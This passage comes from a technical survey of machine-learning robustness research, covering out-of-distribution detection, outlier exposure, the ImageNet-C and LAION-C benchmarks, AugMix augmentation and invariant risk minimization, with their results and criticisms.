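The gains extended to outliers unlike those used in training. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. The choice of outlier collection still mattered, and variety mattered more than size. Noisy copies of the training images did not help, because the classifier learned to recognize the noise. CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, but 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as a much larger sample.

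The method also helped with a surprising failure of density models, which estimate how probable an input is. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually rated photos of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers as unfamiliar was 15.8%, far worse than guessing, and exposure to outliers raised it to 75.8%.

### Why detection suited a safety aim

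A detector's score can trigger an action, whereas a better classifier still gives no warning when it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a model can flag an unusual example for human intervention or proceed with a more conservative fallback policy, the same two responses that *Concrete Problems* had discussed. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, suggests that a robot could hand control to an operator, or that a medical system could pass an input to a doctor.

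Detection also required less information than causal invariance. The baseline works on an already trained classifier, and outlier exposure adds only unlabelled data. Neither needs labelled environments or a stable relation between features and label, but both assume that the classifier will be less certain about the inputs they need to detect.

Human reviewers can still face a heavy workload. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 10,000 images, ten of them outliers. At the false-alarm rates in the table, catching 95% of the outliers would also flag about 3,490 ordinary images for review with the baseline and about 950 with outlier exposure, which is still about a hundred false alarms for every outlier caught.

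Neither Hendrycks and Gimpel nor Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich cite work on causal invariance. This is weak evidence that they neglected it, since a method for predicting well in new environments does not warn when an input is unfamiliar. Their choice of problem is better evidence about which goal attracted safety researchers and their funders. The Future of Life Institute funded the work on outlier exposure.

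### When a familiar correlation breaks

The earlier example of cows and camels shows how often a detector can miss a broken correlation. Background identified the animal correctly in 85% of the pooled training photographs, and shape in 80%. A classifier that weighs both cues correctly gives its answer a probability of 96% when they agree and 59% when they conflict. A detector that flags any answer with a probability below 80% therefore flags every conflict, including a cow with a clear shape on sand.

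In the third country, where the background is wrong 90% of the time, this detector flags 74% of the photographs, compared with 29% in training. An operator who counted the flags would notice the increase. But the system still answers the other 26%, in which background and shape point to the same animal. It gives each of these answers a probability of 96%, although 69% of them are wrong.

A stronger correlation between background and label makes the problem worse. If the background had predicted the correct label in 99% of the training photographs, the classifier would follow the background when the cues conflicted and assign its answer a probability of 96%. The detector would then flag nothing, and the system would be wrong about 90% of the photographs in the third country.

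Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to separate waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each kind appeared on its usual background, from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. They then tested whether a detector would flag scenes of land and water with no bird in them as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 60% of the empty scenes when there was no correlation and 74% when the correlation was 90%. The classifiers labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird".

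These rates varied by about 12 percentage points from run to run, so the increase is uncertain. The effect was clearer with digits on coloured backgrounds, where misses rose from 5% to 30% as the link between colour and digit grew stronger. Detectors that measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data did much better on wholly unrelated images. One missed under 1% of the unrelated images but 69% of the empty scenes when the birds' backgrounds matched 70% of the time.

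Ming and colleagues also trained classifiers with invariance methods. At the same 70% correlation, the detector missed 74.2% of the empty scenes after ordinary training, 72.4% after IRM and 73.8% after risk extrapolation, a related method. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. On this evidence, invariance methods would not have fixed the detectors. However, these methods are designed to help classifiers predict the correct label, and the empty scenes in this test had none.

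Ming and colleagues did not test a pure reversal of the correlation, which would put a waterbird on land, because an empty lake has no bird at all. An experiment with the video game CoinRun comes closer. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, an undated research agenda by Plaut that cites work from 2026, describes his group's experiments on an agent that learned to collect a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. The researchers then moved the coin, which broke its link to the right-hand wall but added nothing unfamiliar to the screen. The agent ran past the coin to the wall.

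Plaut's group let the agent hand control to a more capable mentor, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. One of the two best was to apply the 2016 score to the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. The other was to ask for help at random at each step, so longer attempts were more likely to end in a request. Two detectors that were more elaborate did no better than deciding at random at the start of a level. Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best, and suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than detection researchers usually study. He says asking at random worked only because running to the wall did no harm in this game.

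Invariance methods might not have solved the CoinRun problem either, because the coin and the wall appeared together in every training level. An agent that asks for help can at least get the information missing from those levels elsewhere.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the score will fix such failures. A score like the baseline's measures how uncertain the classifier is about which label to choose, and a distance between features measures how unusual the classifier's features for the input are. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not need to learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a classifier on dogs, a feature-based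 detector had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

Detectors can also make the opposite error, flagging familiar inputs as unfamiliar because the classifier is unsure how to label them. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so this uncertainty is reasonable. Larger models reduce these problems slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images to find the best result that a network's features would allow. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC.

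They also report that outlier exposure can work against the other goal of 2016. It improved detection for most of the new classes they tried, but lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images whose style had changed but whose labels had not. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, but they measured this on familiar data. Li and colleagues also see a more basic tension, because developers design networks and augmentation so that predictions do not change with lighting or position, and then use the same predictions to detect such changes. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a shift or report it.

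This criticism is strongest for detectors that are supposed to recognize a new distribution. *Concrete Problems* aimed for systems that could detect when they were performing badly, and uncertainty about the label is relevant to that goal. Detecting errors was also one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tasks, and their baseline separated correct from incorrect answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%. Plaut's group tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the top probability helped predict whether an answer was correct. It was a better predictor in more capable models, but it was badly calibrated in models fine-tuned for chat. Confidence doesn't help detect errors when a classifier has learned to rely on the background, because the confidence then comes from the same faulty cue as the answer.

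Detection remains the first of two research questions in Plaut's agenda. The second is what an agent should do after it detects a shift. He argues that no training set can cover every situation and that some would be ambiguous whatever the training data. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter, its training doesn't establish whether it may break a vase that now stands there. He sees less need for new general-purpose detectors than for understanding why existing ones fail in agents that act.

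Plaut's group has also tried letting the model decide whether to quit. They told 12 language models, working as agents on 144 simulated tasks, that they could quit and when they should. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment did not test a prompt that only urged safety, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain. The group also proved that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to those it has seen.

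## ImageNet-C and training by augmentation, 2018–2019

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input but does not improve the prediction. Researchers who wanted better predictions on shifted data lacked a standard way to measure progress. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one, ImageNet-C, made by corrupting ordinary ImageNet photographs. Later that year, the training method AugMix greatly reduced classifiers' errors on this benchmark.

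### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, which researchers use for testing. Three types are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four come from digital processing (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions vary randomly where possible, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next. This is covariate shift, because the images change but their correct labels don't. A foggy photograph of a cow should still be labelled as a cow.

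At the time, most research on the robustness of image classifiers concerned worst-case performance on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a particular classifier. ImageNet-C instead measures average performance on distortions that were not designed to fool the classifier.

The test is informative only if the corruptions are new to the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages this and asks researchers who do it to say so. Researchers may use any other training data, crop and mirror images as usual, and apply other distortions, such as uniform noise. They can use four extra corruptions for tuning. The rule reflects earlier experiments in which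 networks trained on one kind of blur failed to generalize to other kinds.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

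The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, mislabels about 70.9%, so its corruption error is 70.9/88.6, or 80%. But ResNet-50 is also better on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. To measure how much accuracy the noise itself costs, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error before dividing:

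$$\frac{70.9 - 23.9}{88.6 - 43.5} = \frac{47.0}{45.1} \approx 104\%$$

The noise therefore reduced ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

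The relative measure somewhat penalizes accurate models, because a corruption can add up to 76.1 percentage points to ResNet-50's error but only 56.5 to AlexNet's. Some newer and larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, the largest that Hendrycks and Dietterich discuss, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, so making networks larger already looked like one way to make them more robust.

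In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) criticized ImageNet-C's choice of corruptions, which includes three noises and four blurs but no occlusions, translations or rotations. In their experiments, a network trained on speckle noise kept 96% of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79% for an ordinary network, and training on one blur helped with other blurs too. Their task had only five broad classes, which may be why robustness transferred better between blurs than in the earlier work. If this transfer holds for ImageNet, a method that handles one noise and one blur can improve seven of the 15 terms in the mCE.

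From the start, Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. The Future of Life Institute funded the work, as it had funded outlier exposure. They also hoped for networks that "do not rely on spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class", which is nearly the same aim as that of invariant risk minimization. But ImageNet-C is a poor test of whether a network relies on such cues, because adding fog or noise to an image doesn't change the background behind the object. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them will still be right whenever it can detect the grass.

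### AugMix

In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues looked for a way to do well on ImageNet-C without training on its corruptions. They used simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterizing an image (reducing its number of colour levels). They removed operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, or cover part of the image, and added no noise or blur.

Suppose the training image $x$ shows a cow. The program builds three chains, each of which applies one, two or three random operations in a row, such as a small rotation followed by a shift to the left. A long chain can make an image unrecognizable, so the program averages the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1. It then blends this average with the original:

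$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

By default, $m$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If $m$ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up half of the new image and the chains contribute 25%, 15% and 10%.

The program makes two such copies of each image. The classifier then produces class probabilities for the original and both copies, which we can call $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Training minimizes

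$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_{c} p_i(c)\log\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)}$$

The left term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The right term is a consistency penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in which $M$ is the average of the three sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero when all three sets agree. For example, if the classifier gives "cow" 90% for the original and one copy but 30% for the other copy, and gives "camel" the rest each time, then $M$ is 70% cow and 30% camel and the divergence is 0.19.

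This penalty does not depend on the label. If a classifier gave "camel" the same probability for all three images, it would incur only the ordinary loss. The penalty would also be close to zero for a classifier that predicted "cow" from the grass, as long as the grass remained recognizable in the copies.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an mCE of 76.7 for the same architecture, so comparisons between the two papers are unreliable. Combining AugMix with training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs given the textures of other pictures, lowered the mCE further to 64.9 but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

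Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the benchmark. Random chains alone reduced the error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 14.7%, adding mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both, which is the full method, lowered it to 11.2%. More than half of the gain came from the variety of the operations. AugMix also served the other goal of *Concrete Problems* by reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on these corrupted images from 23.0% to 8.5%.

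### Invariance specified by hand

Augmentation of this kind pushes the classifier towards invariance, $f(t(x)) \approx f(x)$, for every transformation $t$ on the designer's list. IRM requires labelled environments instead of a list of transformations.

The format of ImageNet-C suited augmentation and gave researchers little reason to use invariance methods. The standard training set was one pool of photographs without environment labels, and shifts and rotations are easy to program. A researcher could have created environments for an invariance method by distorting the images in different ways, but would again have been choosing the irrelevant properties by hand. Neither the ImageNet-C paper nor the AugMix paper cites work on causal invariance. The first came out a few months before IRM and the second a few months after, so the missing citations don't show whether the researchers had considered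 invariance and rejected it.

A designer's list can also be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that makes a picture of one class of bird look like another. Training a classifier to ignore that change would teach it to ignore a feature it needs.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) uses causal theory to explain when augmentation works. In its version of the cow example, the country where someone takes a photograph influences both the landscape $d$ and the animal $y$. The landscape therefore predicts the animal, although neither causes the other. An experimenter could break this link by moving animals to random landscapes. The landscape would then carry no information about the animal, or in Pearl's notation, $p(y\,|\,\mathrm{do}(d)) = p(y)$.

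Moving cows to deserts is impractical, but an engineer may be able to imitate the result by editing photographs. Let $h_d$ be the features that come from the landscape, such as its colours, and $h_y$ those that come from the animal, such as its shape. Let $g$ be the process that combines them into an image. Augmentation simulates an intervention if

$$\text{aug}(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y)$$

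Editing the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the scene before taking it, without altering the animal's features. Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. Random rotation meets it for handwritten digits if the environments differ only in the angle of the digits. Random recolouring only partly meets it for the cow, because the pasture is no longer reliably green but still has the texture of grass.

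Augmentation can help even when it covers only some of the features that come from the environment. In a test with synthetic data, Ilse and colleagues gave a linear model five features that came from the environment and five that came from the target. When they added random noise to all five environmental features, the model predicted as well in new conditions as one that used only the target's features. It still did better than with ordinary training when at least three of the five received noise, even if some of the target's features did too.

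They also developed an algorithm that chooses augmentations from a list of ten. For each one, it trains a classifier to predict which environment an augmented image came from. It keeps the augmentation that gives the lowest classifier accuracy, along with any that give about the same accuracy. The method combines the two approaches, since the designer supplies the list and the environment labels determine the choice.

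Ilse and colleagues tested the algorithm on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, training on three styles and evaluating on the fourth. The algorithm selected changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Average accuracy was 74.9%, against 67.1% for ERM and 70.7% for IRM. On sketches, which have no useful colour, accuracy rose from 54.1% under ERM to 72.2%.

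Applying all ten augmentations instead lowered the average to 58.8%, well below ERM. Random rotation was one cause. It preserves the label but destroys a useful cue, because people and animals are usually upright in pictures.

On a set of digits whose colour was a spurious cue, ERM scored 17.1% after the correlation reversed, IRM 66.9% and the selected augmentations 74.1%, even though IRM was tuned on images from the test environment. But the list of augmentations already included changes of hue, the spurious property. The result shows how well augmentation works when the designer has thought of the right property, and is weaker evidence about cases in which nobody has.

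None of the ten augmentations would move a cow from a pasture to a beach. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes augmentations as interventions that change an image's style but not its content, and notes that people design the usual ones by hand. It also covers methods in which people edit a text just enough to change its label. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) cites work on making interventional augmentations with text-to-image generators. Such a generator could produce a cow on a beach, but a person or a program would still have to choose which background to change it to.

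### When augmentations resemble the test

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded ImageNet-C's corruptions from AugMix, but different operations can produce similar images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur. In their experiments, augmentations that moved or warped the image helped against motion blur, even though none of them included it. Colour augmentations did not help.

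To measure how closely augmentations resembled corruptions, they recorded how each transformation changed the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. They then measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest augmentation that a training scheme produced. Across 512 schemes, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

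Mintun and colleagues then built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's. They set the severities so that an ordinary classifier made about as many errors on the new test as on the old one. The error rates in the table are not divided by AlexNet's. AutoAugment searches for good combinations of operations, Patch Gaussian adds noise to random squares, and DeepAugment distorts an image's internal representation in a neural network.

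| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

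Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage on the new test. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, which is the best evidence against the objection because it shows that some of its robustness extended to corruptions unlike those in training. But this gain depended on the choice of corruptions, and it fell to 3.1 points when Mintun and colleagues left out two of the ten. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions were probably not just harder in general.

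Mintun and colleagues found that only a small share of the augmented images had to resemble a corruption for training to help, and that adding dissimilar augmentations did little harm. A designer who doesn't know what a system will encounter can therefore include many kinds of augmentation. The failure of the full list on PACS shows the limit of this advice, since including an augmentation means assuming that the property it changes is irrelevant. AugMix may reduce this risk by keeping its chains of augmentations short and blending in the original image.

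They recommend splitting corruption types the way data is split, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group for the final test. The spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C don't work well for this because they resemble the main ones.

### Web-scale data and LAION-C

The rule against training on the test corruptions assumes that researchers know what their training data contain. This became unrealistic when they began to train on huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on this data may therefore score well because it has already seen similar corruptions. That is useful to a developer whose system has to work in fog, but the score is no longer good evidence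 of how the model handles corruptions absent from its training data.

LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web. They rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, break it into bent vertical lines, add digital glitches, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five levels of severity, and the images fall into 16 broad classes. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, LAION-C lies about 70 from the web collection and ImageNet-C about 40.

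Li and colleagues checked that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify. They took a large model trained on web data and trained it further on the six distortions. Its accuracy on sticker-covered images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%. They regard these figures as upper bounds, since training on the test distortions defeats the purpose of the benchmark.

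Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards, and did about as well on the other three distortions, although people still did better on the most severe vertical lines. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have improved on unexpected inputs, beyond becoming familiar with common corruptions. This is a substantial change from the "subhuman" classifiers of 2019.

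The models and the people often made mistakes on different images, which suggests that they relied on different cues. Li and colleagues think the models combine many cues, very likely including background pixels. A model can therefore score well on LAION-C while using the scenery to identify an animal, because the distortions do not reverse the link between animals and the places where people usually photograph them.

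## Invariant risk minimization and the theory of its limits

Invariance methods target the kind of correlation that LAION-C leaves intact, such as the link between animals and scenery. They grew out of statistics, where researchers compared data from different experiments to find the causes of a variable. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks as invariant risk minimization (IRM). Within two years other theorists showed that IRM can fail, in one case on a problem almost identical to the one originally used to demonstrate it.

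### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of direct causes. Take a target $Y$, such as the activity of a gene, and several variables that might cause it. If experimenters disturb any of these variables but leave $Y$ itself alone, the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes does not change. In the linear case, the set $S^*$ of direct causes satisfies

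$$Y^e = X^e_{S^*}\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$. The coefficients $\gamma^*$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the causes.

Invariant causal prediction tests, for every subset of the variables, whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and identifies as causes only the variables that belong to every remaining subset. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more after knockouts elsewhere in the genome than in ordinary cells, so the empty subset failed. When the regression included the activity of a particular second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a plausible cause.

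The method comes with a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds because $\hat S$ can contain a false cause only if the test has rejected $S^*$ itself. The drawback is that the method often identifies no causes at all. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so $\hat S$ is almost always empty.

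Researchers don't need to know which variables the experimenters disturbed. They can even create environments by splitting one dataset, as long as they split it by something $Y$ does not influence, such as an earlier event.

*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016) had been public as a draft since January 2015, and its authors presented the journal version to the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Amodei and colleagues could therefore have known of the method, but the paper applied it to gene experiments and an educational study, and it does not carry over to images.

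*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) lists three drawbacks of testing subsets of variables. First, $d$ variables have $2^d$ subsets, or about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Second, the tests reject every useful subset if the regression model is even mildly wrong. Third, and most serious for images, no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label, because a cow can stand on the left of one photograph and on the right of another. It also makes little sense to ask which pixels cause which. Linearity was a smaller obstacle, since Peters and colleagues note that a faster version of their test extends easily to nonlinear models.

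### How IRM works

IRM learns features instead of selecting variables. Let $\Phi$ be a network that turns an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that turns features into a prediction, and let $R^e(f)$ be the average error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e$$

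The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible for these features in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this means the average label for given features must be the same in every environment. Background colour fails this condition in the earlier example, because images with green backgrounds show cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs, of which $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ an effect:

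$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table gives the best linear coefficients in each.

| Inputs used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

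Only the regression on the cause keeps the same coefficient in both environments. But ERM uses both inputs because this lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91 in one environment and from 20 to 0.95 in the other. On the pooled data, it gives the cause a weight of about 0.06 and $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94. If someone then fixed $X_2$ at a million, every prediction would be wrong by more than 900,000.

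Training for the worst of the two environments doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and every such weighting produces a predictor that relies heavily on $X_2$. Invariant causal prediction fails here too, because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same variance in every environment.

IRM's exact problem is hard to solve, since each constraint contains its own search for the best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

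$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient indicates whether scaling the predictor's outputs up or down would reduce its error in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient penalty.

The example shows how the penalty works. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ with squared error, half the gradient is

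$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + b^2$$

With the pooled weights, the gradient is 0.59 in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 in the other. The two cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the weights unchanged, but IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them. The expression above is zero for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 1 or 0, which gives either the causal predictor or one that always outputs zero. The causal predictor has the lower error, so IRMv1 with a large $\lambda$ comes close to it.

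### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label. They then reversed the colour of 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment, while shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in all three.

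| Method | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relies on colour, so its accuracy falls far below chance when the correlation between colour and label reverses. IRM comes within about six percentage points of the grayscale network, which receives no colour information, even though IRM's training does not specify that colour is the unstable cue.

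The way Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings weakens their results. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) observe that Arjovsky and colleagues selected the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random choices of settings, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the test environment. But when they selected a network using only the training environments, as a developer would have to, IRMv1's test error was notably worse than that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

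### How many environments the theory requires

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* gives a simple bound on the expected loss in any environment. Suppose that the probability of each label given the features differs by at most $\delta$ between any two environments, including unseen ones, that the expected loss in training is at most $\epsilon$ for every value of the features, and that no single loss exceeds $C$. The expected loss in any environment is then at most $\epsilon + C\delta$. If $C$ is 1, a training error of 5% and a $\delta$ of 0.1 limit the error elsewhere to 15%. But a developer can measure $\delta$ only across the training environments, so using the bound to justify IRM requires a reason to believe that invariance there extends to unseen environments.

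Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting. They assume that the target is a linear function of hidden stable features plus noise, and that the $d$ observed inputs are a linear mixture of these and other, unstable features. If the learned representation has rank $r$, which is roughly the number of separate features it keeps, the theorem requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

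training environments. For 784 inputs and a representation of rank 10, that is at least 853 environments. They also have to differ from one another in enough ways. Two random halves of a dataset do not count, because both follow the same distribution, and splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the method is looking for.

Arjovsky and colleagues call this theorem pessimistic and point out that two environments were enough in Colored MNIST. They hoped to prove a nonlinear version in which each new environment would rule out some of the remaining false solutions, but could not, so when they published IRM, it had no guarantee for the deep networks it was meant for.

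### When people supply the labels

Arjovsky and colleagues make a substantial concession in the dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, that ends their paper. Eric argues that most supervised learning, including image classification, predicts labels that people assigned by looking at the input, so the pixels cause the label through the annotator's judgement. If annotators agree with one another and work the same way in every environment, $p(y|x)$ is stable. Irma concludes that ERM then has "great chances of succeeding", and that this explains why it works so well in practice.

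ImageNet fits this description. People labelled the photographs by looking at them, and corrupting an image leaves its correct label unchanged. A classifier's errors on ImageNet-C therefore come from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and a natural remedy is to make the training inputs more varied, as augmentation and pretraining do. Eric himself says that ERM can reach invariance if it has data from many environments and some model in its class makes no errors. A safety researcher who accepted this argument had a principled reason to work on data before invariance, but the argument came too late to influence the design of ImageNet-C.

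Eric and Irma also discuss the argument's limits. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data in many ways, and standard training tends to find the simplest, such as calling any large green texture a cow. A stable $p(y|x)$ does not prevent this, and Eric suggests that methods based on invariance could sometimes help. The argument also does not apply if the label is not derived from the input. Irma's example is an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy, where the disease causes both the image and the label. Hendrycks and Gimpel used medical diagnosis as one of the applications to motivate their work on safety, so an argument that suits ImageNet may not cover the systems that worried safety researchers most.

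The argument also does not cover Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels and then assign colours based on the resulting labels, so colour carries information about the label that shape does not. Without the flips, a network that read every digit correctly would gain nothing from colour. Careful annotators do not produce this kind of noise, so IRM's success on Colored MNIST is weak evidence of how much it would help on well-labelled photographs.

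### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM for classification. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and it determines the averages of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I)$$

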